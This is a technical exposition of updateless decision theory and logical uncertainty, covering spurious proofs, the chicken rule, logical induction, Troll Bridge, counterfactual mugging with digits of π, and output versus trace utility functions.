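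The first condition must require provability, not just truth. Let $G(1) = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $G(2) = 7$. If the agent takes one box, $G(A) = U$ is true, because $G$ has the right value at the action the agent takes. If the first condition required only truth, $G$ would count as a utility function, and so would any other function with the right value at 1. But the agent cannot prove $G(A) = U$ without also proving that it will not take both boxes.

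### Can anyone influence a constant?

Nesov accepts that `world()` has a fixed output, 1,000,000, which the agent's decision does not change. But the agent does not know this output, and the output depends on what `agent()` returns, which the agent settles by deciding. Most mathematical facts are ones the agent can only try to discover. It usually cannot discover facts about its own decision in advance, but it can make them true, along with everything it has proved to follow from them. Nesov calls this ambient control because the agent exerts it wherever something depends logically on its decision, not from any one location.

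One critic replied to Nesov that this stretches the word "control". He said that whether he has an odd or even number of eyes open is a mathematical function of him, but that he would not claim to control it unless, say, a lamp lit up when the number was odd. Nesov answered that a decision theory needs a notion of control to work out the consequences of each possible decision, so that the agent can rank them by its preferences. If an agent can value abstract objects, the notion has to cover them. It then also covers the physical world, which can be treated as another mathematical structure.

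A critic who objects to the word "control" for something that never changes can call it logical dependence and still accept every step of the agent's calculation. Most of the abstract functions that depend on a person interest nobody. This is consistent with Nesov's theory, in which an agent cares about such a function only if it appears in the agent's preference.

The critic also feared that preferences about abstract objects would add all the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics. Nesov agreed that this was frightening. He had hoped to avoid it by limiting preferences to programs, but his own work had led him back to the harder problem of preferences about abstract objects.

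A second objection concerns the action that the agent rejects. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that functional decision theory requires us to suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than what it does, without explaining how to work out what would follow. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles, and discuss proof search as one of two attempts to formalize them. Slepnev's algorithm does give a way to work out what follows, at least when the agent knows the whole of a deterministic world. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent makes only the first theorem's premise true, and so gets $1,000,000. The second theorem is true only because its premise is false, and nothing in the argument shows that the agent *would have* got $1,000. A reader of Slepnev's post pointed out that this "would have" has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the agent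 found the proof. Slepnev claims to have explained only an agent's suppositions about its own actions, and says that the method fails if one agent applies it to another.

### Why the agent must not be able to prove its own action

Both the choice in Newcomb's problem and the uniqueness of $F$ require that the agent cannot prove that it won't take some possible action. Nesov considers an agent that proves $A = 2$ and still has time to search. Since $A = 1$ is then provably false, the agent can also prove $A = 1 \Rightarrow U = 100{,}000$, or the same with any larger number. It picks a number larger than the utility of any other action and takes action 1, which contradicts $A = 2$. If the theory is consistent, the agent therefore cannot find a proof of $A = 2$ until it is almost out of time. Someone else with more time can prove what the agent will do.

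Knowing the utility in advance would be just as bad. If the agent knew that $U = 1{,}000$ and proved $A = 1 \Rightarrow U = 500$, action 1 would imply a contradiction, so the agent could again prove anything about that action.

In these examples, a false premise makes a rejected action look too good, and the agent would then take it. A false premise can also make the best action look bad, and then nothing exposes the mistake. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works through an example of this, the "5-and-10 problem". The agent can take $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. For each action, it tries possible utilities in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. Suppose it knows that it tries 5 first for taking $5 and 0 first for taking $10.

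The derivation uses Löb's theorem. If a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement "the agent takes $5". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then "the agent does not take $10" is provable too.
3. Then "taking $10 implies utility 0" is provable, because its premise is false.
4. The agent tries 0 first for taking $10, so it keeps the value 0. For taking $5 it keeps the value 5, which it can read off the world program.
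5. Five is more than 0, so the agent takes $5, and P is true.

This proves "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, P is provable without any supposition, so the agent takes $5. Every statement it has proved is true, including "taking $10 implies utility 0", which is true because the agent does not take the $10. People call such a statement a spurious counterfactual, and its proof a spurious proof. If the agent had first tried 10 as the utility of taking $10, it would have found the correct value and taken the larger amount.

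In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) constructs an agent that checks a proof it receives from another program. That program looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that any other action yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, the agent acts on it, and the statement becomes true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, although the other action would have made the world program return 10. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem.

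This matters for Dai's unspecified mathematical intuition, because an intuition that produces only valid arguments can still lead an agent to a bad choice. Slepnev adds that this could happen by accident. Suppose the world program performs a very long calculation before it returns 10. The natural proof that the better action yields 10 then becomes longer, but the spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't involve that part of the program. An agent that looks for short proofs first may find the spurious one. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent would choose the right action, but only because of the same spurious proof.

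### Bounded search and the chicken rule

One repair is already part of Slepnev's 2010 algorithm. The agent goes through all proofs up to the length limit and compares the results, instead of acting on the first proof it finds. If there were a short proof of "taking $10 implies utility 0" in the 5-and-10 problem, the agent would also find the proof of "taking $10 implies utility 10". Together they would let it prove an enormous utility for taking $10, so it would take the $10 and the first statement would be false. A short spurious proof therefore cannot exist if the proof system is reliable. But the limit has to be high enough for the agent to find the natural proofs and derive their consequences. Slepnev later objected that nothing in the world program determines how high that is, so the programmer has to put in an arbitrary number.

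In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), which develops an idea of Slepnev's and Nesov's, the agent needs no limit. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. The agent can use it to find out whether a statement is provable, by asking about a program that searches all proofs and stops when it finds the right one. The agent then follows three steps:

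1. If the proof system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that the action provably implies. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

The first step is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov had written it earlier that year as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

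In Newcomb's problem, the two sensible theorems still follow from the code of the world program. If the system also proved that action 1 implies a utility of 42, it would prove that the agent does not take action 1, because action 1 also implies a utility of 1,000,000. The first step would then make the agent take action 1, so the system would have proved a falsehood. This cannot happen if the system proves only true statements, so the agent finds one utility for each action and takes one box.

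The same rule blocks the derivation in the 5-and-10 problem. If "the agent does not take $10" is provable, the agent takes the $10. So "the agent takes $5" no longer follows from its own provability, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

Benson-Tilsen considers agents that lack the chicken rule, have a halting oracle and know their own search order. He proves that only one kind of order guarantees the best action whatever the true utilities are. For every action, the agent must first try a value at least as high as any possible utility. If that value is higher than anything the world program can return, the agent could prove that an action yields it only by proving that it will not take that action. It would then take some action to which it had assigned the impossible value, and the proof system would again have proved a falsehood. Trying the highest value first therefore has the same effect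 as the chicken rule.

Benson-Tilsen is still dissatisfied with the rule because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) restates Slepnev's agent in a logic that has a symbol for "it is provable that". Later agents in this logic look for a proof of the best outcome first and do not need a separate chicken rule. They can still fail in a world that depends on what is provable about them. Suppose action 2 always leads to the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 leads to the worst outcome if it is provable that the agent does not take it, and to the best outcome otherwise. If the agent took action 1, no sound system could prove that it doesn't, so it would get the best outcome. But the agent cannot prove this in advance, so it takes action 2.

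Slepnev's second step causes problems in less contrived cases. He notes that games between players with different payoffs often contain actions whose utility the agent cannot prove, and says he has no good solution for them. In many more cases, an agent without an oracle will run out of time before it finds a proof, and it will then need probabilities for what `world()` returns.

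## Uncertainty about what a computation returns

When an agent cannot prove what a program returns, Dai's theory gets probabilities from the mathematical intuition $M$, which must serve two different purposes.

Omega's code may be too long for S to run, so S has to estimate what it returns, as people do with a distant digit of π. S also has to judge what the code would return if S refused to pay, even if S is in fact going to pay.

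Estimates improve with computing time. An agent that knew all of mathematics would not need them, but it would still need suppositions. If S returns "Qg7" in the chess program G, then every execution history in which S returns "Qb2" is impossible. McAllister's $M$ therefore has to give all its weight to impossible histories on the supposition that S returns "Qb2". Without this weight, S could not compare "Qb2" with the move it makes.

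### Conditioning on one's own choice

A natural way to do both jobs at once is to use a single probability distribution $P$ that covers S's own output along with everything else, and to define

$$M(X, Y, E) = P(E \mid S(X) = Y) = \frac{P(E \text{ and } S(X) = Y)}{P(S(X) = Y)}.$$

Making S artificially unsure of its choice would avoid dividing by 0, but Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory because conditioning can go wrong even when every probability is positive.

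In their example, an agent is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. Say the actions pay $5 and $10, and an agent damaged by cosmic rays would spend $8 to have itself reset. If the agent takes the $10, it is probably damaged and ends up with about $2. It therefore prefers the $5 and never tests its low estimate of the $10 action. The conditional probability correctly reflects the likely cause of this agent taking the $10, but the agent needs to know the consequences of taking it.

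Conditioning can also mislead an agent that has no idea what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein describe an investor who faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and who predicts the investor perfectly, sends a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or if there is a scandal and the investor would refuse. On receiving the message, the investor reasons that paying goes with a loss of $100 million and refusing with a loss of $150 million, and so pays, although the payment cannot affect whether there is a scandal.

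Conditioning on a whole policy, before any message arrives, avoids this mistake. The chance of a scandal is then 0.4% under either policy. An investor whose policy is to pay loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars on average, and one whose policy is to refuse loses 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million. But conditioning on a policy does not help the agent in the cosmic-ray example, because having a policy of taking the $10 is also evidence of damage.

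### Coin tosses for every sentence

In 2012 Fallenstein proposed a concrete model in which impossible histories get some weight. It starts with all the sentences of Peano arithmetic up to some enormous length. A logical world is any way of marking each of these sentences true or false. The agent goes through a much larger, but still finite, number of theorems, discards every world that they show to be contradictory, and gives the remaining worlds equal probability.

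Suppose the only two sentences are "S pays" and "Omega predicts payment", which gives four possible worlds. If the theorems show that Omega's prediction always matches S's action, only two worlds remain, one in which both sentences are true and one in which both are false. Omega then predicts payment with probability 1 if S pays and 0 if S refuses. These are the numbers $a$ and $b$ that S needed in counterfactual mugging, and S found them without knowing whether it would pay.

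If the theorems do not connect the two sentences, all four worlds remain, and $a$ and $b$ are both ½. S then refuses because its choice seems to make no difference to the prediction. In this tiny version, S cannot recognise a reliable Omega unless it can prove that Omega is reliable.

Fallenstein's agent applies the chicken rule to policies, immediately following any policy that has probability 0. This never happens, because a proof system that proves only truths cannot rule out the world in which exactly the true sentences are marked true. The agent follows its actual policy in that world, so that policy has positive probability. The agent can therefore condition on every policy.

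It can do this only because its search stops. If the search went far enough, the theorems would include a complete simulation of the original agent, and every policy but one would have probability 0. Fallenstein was unsure whether equal weights were useful and offered them mainly as something concrete to prove theorems about. One reader objected that the model avoids the hard part, reconciling short proofs that support a probability with long proofs that give certainty.

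The researcher Vanessa Kosoy used Fallenstein's approach in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (Kosoy, 2014). Kosoy explained it as tossing a fair coin for every statement and tossing them all again if the results contain a contradiction of length $D$ or less. Kosoy also separated uncertainty about mathematics from uncertainty about which program is the universe. In slightly adapted notation, the value of a policy $f$ is

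$$V(f) = E_{\text{logic}}\big[\,E_{\text{programs}}(U) \;\big|\; S \text{ implements } f\,\big].$$

The inner expectation averages the utility over all programs, using the universal prior. This average is a fixed number, much like the output of Slepnev's `world()`, but the agent does not know it. The outer expectation averages over the values the number might have, given that S implements $f$. Kosoy's formula assigns a value to each policy but gives no practical way for an agent to compute it.

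### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and other researchers published in 2016, is a theory of how beliefs about mathematics should improve over time. According to Demski and Pace's summary in *Logical Induction*, the theory's standard for good beliefs is that it should be computationally difficult to win bets against them.

The theory treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. Each day, the market sets new prices and a separate process proves more theorems. A trader is an efficient program that buys and sells shares based on the prices. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days.

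A trader's shares have a range of possible values on a given day, one for each assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far allow. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable market can meet this criterion, though their algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

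Suppose the market price of shares in "this digit of π is a 7" stays at 15 cents for digits that are too distant to compute in time. A trader can sell one share for each digit. About a tenth of the shares will eventually pay out, so the trader gains about 5 cents per digit, and the total grows without limit. These gains stop growing without limit only if prices approach 10 cents. The guarantee sets no deadline for this, and the price for any particular digit may be badly wrong.

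Logical induction improves estimates but does not solve the problem of supposition. If the market assigns a probability of one in a million to "the agent takes the $10" and nine in ten million to "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing", then the conditional probability of getting nothing is 0.9. A trader who knows this is wrong can gain almost nothing by correcting it, because the shares are worth at most a ten-thousandth of a cent. If the agent never takes the $10, the market may never receive evidence about what would have happened.

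A common remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes an action regardless of its expected utility on rare occasions that the market cannot predict. This gives the market evidence about what each action leads to. But if the agent takes an action only when exploring, the probabilities conditional on that action describe what happens during exploration, which may differ from what would happen if the agent chose the action deliberately.

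Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, discusses a problem called Troll Bridge that takes advantage of this. The agent would like to cross a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent is exploring. Crossing deliberately would be safe. The agent can nevertheless reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Given the proof, the market would put a low value on crossing, so the agent cannot have crossed deliberately. It must have been exploring.
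3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.

So if it is provable that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing leads to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove outright that crossing leads to an explosion. From then on it crosses only when exploring, and every such crossing ends in an explosion. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, but thought it applied even to an agent that initially believed, correctly, that crossing was safe.

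### A digit of π as the coin

Estimates raise a further question, which is whether an updateless agent should act on what it learns by thinking. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid had it been even. As a program that returns the agent's gain, this is

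```
def P():
    if digit(10000) % 2 == 0:
        return -100 if S("even") == "pay" else 0
    return 10000 if Omega(S, "even") == "pay" else 0
```

The digit is 8, so P never reaches its last line. Suppose S considers both parities equally likely and trusts Omega's predictions. Paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0. Once S has computed the digit, paying is worth −$100.

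Partial knowledge need not change the choice. If S gives probability $p$ to the digit being even, paying is worth

$$10{,}000(1 - p) - 100p = 10{,}000 - 10{,}100p,$$

which is positive until $p$ reaches about 0.99. An agent that is 90% sure that the digit is even still values paying at $910.

With an ordinary coin, the ½ is a weight in the utility function, so it stays the same whatever S learns. In the π version there is only one program, and the ½ comes from $M$. Under Dai's rule, S does not treat its input "even" as evidence, but it may still compute the digit and use the result. S could therefore be updateless about everything it observes and still refuse to pay.

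Omega's prediction is also harder to define. Take the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and an agent that pays if `is_odd(pi(10001))` is true. Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were even, but running the agent's code only shows that it pays, because the digit is odd. Nesov therefore has Omega replace the expression with `false` and run the altered code, in which the agent does not pay. This involves no contradiction, since the altered code is just a different program. In practice, though, the agent may not compute the digit in one identifiable place, and Omega would have to find every part of the agent that depends on it.

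One critic asked Nesov what an agent would do if 1 were even, and argued that such questions have no objective answer because the result depends on how Omega makes its changes. An agent that knew Omega's code would therefore alter its own code to get the reward. The critic suggested that Omega instead ask what the agent would do if it were *told* that the digit was even, which has a definite answer because Omega can run the agent's code on that input. Nesov accepted that making 1 even would require much more pervasive changes, but saw no difference in principle.

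Dai thought the problem might be about an agent's uncertainty over its own code. An agent that computes "even" cannot tell whether the digit is even or Omega has altered the agent inside a simulation. If it is in the simulation, its answer determines whether the real agent receives $10,000. It can therefore decide to pay without supposing that a mathematical truth could have been different.

Omega might also choose the digit because it knows the digit is even, and so collect $100 every time. Nesov stipulates that Omega's decision to play does not depend on the digit. In a later discussion, one participant suggested that Omega toss a coin to decide whether to ask for money on even or odd digits. The agent can then accept the bet as fair, even if it can tell immediately what the digit is.

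### When thinking counts as updating

The case for paying after computing the digit is strongest when an agent designs its successor. Slepnev (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, imagines an agent that cannot compute the millionth digit of π and has to write a program to face Omega in its place. The program will have all the computing power it needs. The agent only has to decide whether the program pays, which amounts to taking or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The agent takes the bet, so it writes a program that pays.

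When the program runs, it computes the digit and finds it as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. If it then applied ordinary expected utility, it would refuse. An agent that wants its successors to decide as it would have wished therefore has to give them a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that they keep using even after they learn whether the statements are true. Slepnev found this conclusion startling but saw no clear way to avoid it.

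A participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* distinguished two kinds of learning. An updateless agent has preferences over a fixed collection of possible worlds. It learns from most observations only where it is in this collection, and it has good reason to keep caring about the other worlds, but it learns from a mathematical discovery what the collection contains. On this view, computing the digit shows that the world in which Omega pays was never in the collection, and the agent should refuse to pay. This explains why someone might treat a digit of π differently from a coin flip, but the earlier agent still has its reason to build a program that pays.

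*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) raises the same issue with a bargain between an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants staples. If a certain digit of π is odd, the paperclip agent controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit is even, the staple agent controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. Before either knows the digit, both would gain by agreeing that whoever has control will produce what the other wants. Each then expects ½ × 10²⁰ of its preferred object instead of ½ × 10¹⁰. The digit turns out to be odd, and the paperclip agent has to decide whether to honor the bargain by making 10²⁰ staples, even though the case in which it would have received paperclips in return is mathematically impossible.

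Dai connects this to people with different utility functions who build an AI together. They can agree now on how much weight each function gets, but they will probably find those weights wrong once they know more of the relevant mathematics. They can instead let the AI work out the weights later, but by then that knowledge may favour one side. Dai leaves open which they should do.

An agent with a fixed logical prior should still do useful calculations. If someone offers it an ordinary bet on a digit of π, for example, it should compute the digit first. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Slepnev, 2013) describes an algorithm that does this and still pays Omega. Slepnev developed it with Paul Christiano from Dai's earlier ideas and called it UDT1.5.

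The algorithm gives weights to several sets of axioms, for example Peano arithmetic with "the digit is even" added and Peano arithmetic with "the digit is odd" added. One of these is inconsistent, but the agent's creators do not know which. The algorithm then considers random valid proofs, with shorter proofs more likely. Among the proofs that an action leads to some utility, it calculates how often each particular utility appears. If each extra symbol halves a proof's weight, a natural 20-symbol proof that an action yields 10 counts about a million times as much as a spurious 40-symbol proof that it yields 0. Slepnev weights proofs this way because spurious ones often have to simulate the whole agent, which makes them longer.

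UDT1.5 chooses a program to run next rather than an output. In an even $1 bet on the digit's parity, naming a parity straight away is worth nothing on average, while a program that computes the digit and then bets wins $1 under either set of axioms, so UDT1.5 computes the digit. In the mugging, a program that computes the digit and refuses to pay if it is even gains nothing under either set of axioms, while one that always pays is worth $4,950 on average, so UDT1.5 chooses to always pay. UDT1.5 relies on someone having supplied suitable weights for the axioms.

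*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the more general question of when agents keep their properties over time, which the paper calls tiling. Earlier work studied agents that had to prove that their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle to this. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, including results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

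### Choosing a policy before thinking further

Agents that use logical induction pay Omega only under some decision rules. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (Demski, 2017) compares two such agents over a series of decisions. One maximizes the utility it currently expects in the present round, so it treats the digit as settled and refuses to pay. The other follows whichever policy has the highest average utility over all rounds so far. If each round uses a new digit, about half the digits are even, and a policy of paying averages about $4,950 per round. This agent pays, but only because someone has placed its decision in a suitable series.

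*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* drops the series and instead has the agent run a logical inductor for a short time, then choose a policy using the inductor's early beliefs. The policy determines how the agent should use the inductor's later beliefs. Suppose the agent chooses its policy after 1,000 steps and acts after a million. If the digit takes 50,000 steps to compute, the agent still considers both parities equally likely when it chooses, so it adopts a policy of paying. If the digit takes 500 steps, the agent already knows that the digit is even, and it refuses.

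Choosing earlier makes the agent pay in more cases, but it also requires trusting cruder beliefs. Demski gives no rule for finding the right moment and calls the method "a dirty trick". The method does handle several other problems; for instance, the investor adopts a policy of refusing the researcher's demand. It still fails on Troll Bridge, because the time allowed for the early beliefs grows from one problem to the next and the agent eventually finds the proof.

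Demski also draws a more general conclusion about suppositions. Someone outside a decision problem can insert different agents and see what happens, but an agent inside it cannot. The agent can do something similar by returning to an early state of its beliefs, in which its choice was still open. There are many such states, each reached after a different amount of computation, and Demski sees no basis for calling any one of them correct.

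Alex Appel, who posts on LessWrong as Diffractor, suggests a way to choose among past states. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) calls an observation plannable if the agent could have decided in advance how to react to it, and unplanned if it could not or did not. Many results of thinking are unplanned, so an agent that relied entirely on its earliest plan would have no good response to them.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* (Appel, 2024) begins with the usual reason to think before acting. Let $V(a)$ be the value that the agent will later assign to action $a$. Then

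$$E\big[\max_a V(a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a E\big[V(a)\big],$$

because an agent that waits can pick the best action in each case. In the even bet on a digit, the left side is $1 and the right side is 0. Appel argues that logical inductors will come to prefer waiting for this reason, provided that an action is worth at least as much after waiting as it would be now. This can fail if an opponent can see a commitment that the agent makes now but cannot predict what the agent will decide later. It can also fail if the agent expects its later estimates to be predictably wrong.

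Appel's agent therefore uses its current beliefs to evaluate a choice's effects on the future. For effects on other branches, it uses the beliefs of its most recent past self that could still commit to a choice and did not yet know which branch it would be in. In the mugging, that past self is the agent just before it learned the digit, so the agent pays. It cannot use the beliefs of a counterpart in a world where the digit is odd, because Appel sees no objective fact about what anyone would believe if the digits of π were different.

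The agent does not always have to act on these past beliefs. It may abandon the plan if the consequences turn out to be far more important than its earlier self expected, but it should still keep the commitment if it can do so without giving up much. Appel was still somewhat confused about when an agent should defer to its earlier selves, and had not managed to fully combine the algorithm with a logical inductor.

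In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024), Martín Soto accepts that an agent should be updateless if it has a prior and wants only to maximize expected value by that prior, but he doubts that it should want only this. An agent that stops learning may remain stuck with a bad prior, and several such agents may fail to coordinate.

Soto illustrates the second danger with the game of Chicken. Suppose two agents can each commit to being aggressive, which yields 10 if the other gives way and −20 if neither does. Giving way yields 0. An agent that starts out 80% sure that the other will give way expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 from committing. It also has a reason to commit before thinking further, because if it worked out that its opponent would be aggressive, it would want to give way, and the opponent could exploit this. If both agents reason this way, both commit and lose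 20 each.

Soto argues against having an agent learn everything and decide afterwards which information to use. If this later decision depends on what the agent has learned, he says, others can still exploit the dependence, and if it does not, the agent might as well not have learned anything. He expects no simple rule for which facts an agent should update on. The agent has to guess whether a calculation will help or hurt before it knows the result.

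## Valuing what a program returns or how it runs

Dai's agent assigns utility to the way programs run, while Slepnev's agent assigns it to the number one program returns. These preferences can differ, because two programs can return the same number after very different computations. For a program P, a trace utility is a function $u(E)$ of P's execution history $E$, and an output utility is a function $v(r)$ of the value $r$ that P returns. In the chess program G, an output utility can distinguish only a win from a loss. A trace utility can also depend on which move won and how many steps `result` took to find the mate.

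Every output utility is also a trace utility, because the execution history of a program that halts includes the value it returns. Dai's definition is therefore more general for a fixed list of programs.

Slepnev (2011), in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, accepts that defining utility over programs' execution histories is general, but asks how it could make an agent care about the real world. Nobody knows the true physics, and it seems difficult to find humans, or even paperclips, in the execution history of an arbitrary physics program. Slepnev suggests defining preferences over strings of bits instead. For example, the agent could try to raise the weight that the universal prior gives to a string describing the shape of a paperclip. This weight is a mathematical constant, but its definition refers to every program, including those that run the agent, so the agent can exert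 ambient control over it.

Only outputs matter here, but the utility need not be a sum of separate utilities for each program. Slepnev mentions an agent that makes the weights of a paperclip string and a staple string as close as possible. For this agent, more weight on the staple string is good while it has less weight than the paperclip string and bad once it has more.

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (Kosoy 2015) allows outputs that never end. It represents a universe as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and a bounded utility function assigns a number to each sequence. Kosoy's example is an agent that likes gliders in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. A program can print the state of the grid after every step, forever. The agent's utility is a count of the gliders in the printed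 states, with later steps given less weight, so it doesn't depend on how the program calculates each state.

### Turning a trace into an output

If P halts and $u$ is computable, one can turn a preference about how P runs into a preference about an output by writing a wrapper:

```
def W():
    trace = run_and_record(P)
    return u(trace)
```

W runs P step by step, keeps the full record, and returns the record's utility. If S returning Y means that P runs as $E$, it also means that W returns $u(E)$. So an agent that wants W to return a high number ranks its choices the same way as an agent with utility $u$.

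In counterfactual mugging, for instance, P returns nothing, so a utility function over P's output cannot express a preference for money. Wrappers for P("heads") and P("tails") can return the final balances, and Slepnev's `world()` computes both balances and returns their average. A single wrapper can likewise run any finite list of halting programs and combine their results, even if the utility is not a sum over the programs.

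Kosoy used a similar construction to answer a reader who asked whether the glider utility could recognise a Game of Life running on the reader's own computer. Suppose a program $P$ prints a description of our universe, and a short program $h$ extracts the state of the grid from that description. Running $P$ and then $h$ is equivalent to running a single program, only slightly longer than $P$, whose output is in the format that the utility function takes as input. A list of all programs already includes this combined program.

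The same idea had come up in the comments on Slepnev's post. One reader pointed out that a physical description of a memory chip looks nothing like the string stored on it, and another replied that a relatively short program converts one into the other. The first reader suspected that instructions for finding and reading the memory could often be longer than a description of the universe and the string together. As a test, the reader suggested running a ready-made Game of Life computer and trying to read its memory from the raw data.

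The wrapper W fails if P never halts, because W never reaches its last line. A wrapper that stops early can still give an approximate answer if later steps matter less and less. Suppose an agent gets $2^{-t}$ units of utility for each step $t$ at which the grid contains a glider. The steps after the twentieth are worth at most $2^{-20}$ units together, so a wrapper that stops after step 20 is wrong by less than a millionth of a unit.

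Other utilities do not allow this. Kosoy describes a universe in which an agent can press a button at any time, and gets utility 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. A wrapper can return 1 as soon as the record contains a press, but it can never safely return 0, because the agent might still press the button later. Kosoy would not allow this utility function, because a history must be worth at least as much as the limit of the utilities of histories that match it for longer and longer. The later the first press, the longer a history matches the one with no press, yet every history with a press is worth 1 and the one with no press is worth 0. This requirement does permit the opposite utility function, which is 1 only if the agent never presses the button, even though no wrapper can ever confirm that the agent never will.

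A utility can also be uncomputable when P halts. Suppose P writes another program and then halts, and the agent wants the second program to run forever. No algorithm can decide, for every program P might write, whether it runs forever, so no wrapper can compute this utility in general. Nesov's axioms could still define it.

A simpler wrapper avoids both limits:

```
def T():
    for step in run(P):
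        print(step)
```

T prints P's execution history as P runs, so T's output is P's trace. A utility function on infinite sequences can then give this output whatever value $u$ gave the trace. This utility function need not be computable, because T doesn't have to compute it, although an agent may find an uncomputable one very hard to use. Anyone who is free to choose the programs can therefore express a preference about traces as a preference about outputs. The distinction matters more when the programs and their weights are already given.

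### Programs that return the same value

An output utility stays the same if someone replaces a program with another that provably returns the same value. Nesov relies on this in *Controlling Constant Programs* when he replaces `agent()` in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has different code. The execution history of `world()` may change completely, but the agent derives the same consequences and takes one box.

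An agent can replace one program with another in its preference only if it can prove that they return the same value. For example, it cannot replace `world()` with the number 1,000,000, because before it decides, it cannot prove that the two are equal. Programs that return the same value can also differ in how easy it is to prove things about them, and an agent with limited time may act well on one and badly on the other. The behavior of even an agent with an output utility therefore depends on how its preference is written.

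Another example compares a simulation with a lookup table. Program C takes one of 1,048,576 possible questions, simulates a person thinking about it, and returns the person's yes-or-no answer. Program L stores all of those answers and looks up the one for the question it is given. Both programs return the same answer to every question, so an output utility cannot favour either, but a trace utility can because C's history contains somebody thinking and L's contains only a lookup.

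L itself hardly matters to an agent that uses the universal prior, because L stores more than a million bits and so has a weight below $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ unless the answers follow some pattern. A shorter program could fill in the table before using it, but the obvious way to do that is to simulate the person 1,048,576 times.

The contrast is sharper between a program that simulates a person for an hour and then returns 0 and a program that only returns 0. A LessWrong post on decision theory describes two versions of Omega that both simulate you for an hour and then output 0. One tortures the simulation, and the other tries to give it what it values. Most people would prefer the second, even if they never found out which one had run. No utility function on Omega's output can express this preference. One reader replied that simulating someone should itself count as an output, but that would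 mean giving up the usual definition of an output.

An output utility can do better than this if the list contains more programs. Suppose S decides how the simulated person will spend the hour:

```
def A():
    simulate(person, S("hour"))
    return 0
```

S can return "pleasant" or "painful". If A is the only program on the list, an agent with an output utility is indifferent between the two. But a list of all programs also contains a version of A that makes the same call to S and returns a log of the simulation. If the utility function assigns higher utility to logs of pleasant hours, S returns "pleasant", and the person in A also has a pleasant hour.

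The same argument works for any program that calls S, because another program can always make the same calls and print the steps. So if the list includes all programs, an agent with an output utility can still care about computations that a particular program hides. But it gives them weight only through the programs that print them, and those weights may be very different from the ones a trace utility would use.

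### The seconds before the output begins

Dai objected to Kosoy's use of outputs for this reason. A program that simulates a universe can print it from the start or begin printing at some later time $T$. The second option takes extra bits to specify $T$, but some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Kosoy concludes that moments at easily described times get extra weight, because fairly short programs have outputs that begin with them. An agent whose utility function mostly counts the beginning of a sequence would therefore still care a lot about the distant future.

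In the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Dai asked, "Why care only about the output bits, and not the internal computations?" He pointed out that a program whose output begins at a remote but easily described moment still has to compute everything that happened before. If the agent also cared about this internal computation, the easily described moment would matter much less by comparison.

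Suppose a universe takes 1,000 bits to simulate, and $T = 10^{100}$ seconds takes another 30 bits to specify. The program that starts printing at $T$ then has weight $2^{-1030}$. A typical earlier second has no short description and takes about 332 bits to specify, so the program that starts printing there has weight $2^{-1332}$. An agent that valued only the beginnings of outputs would care about the second after $T$ roughly $10^{91}$ times as much as the earlier one. But the program that starts printing at $T$ also simulates the earlier second before it prints anything, so an agent that values what happens inside a computation has no such reason to favour one over the other.

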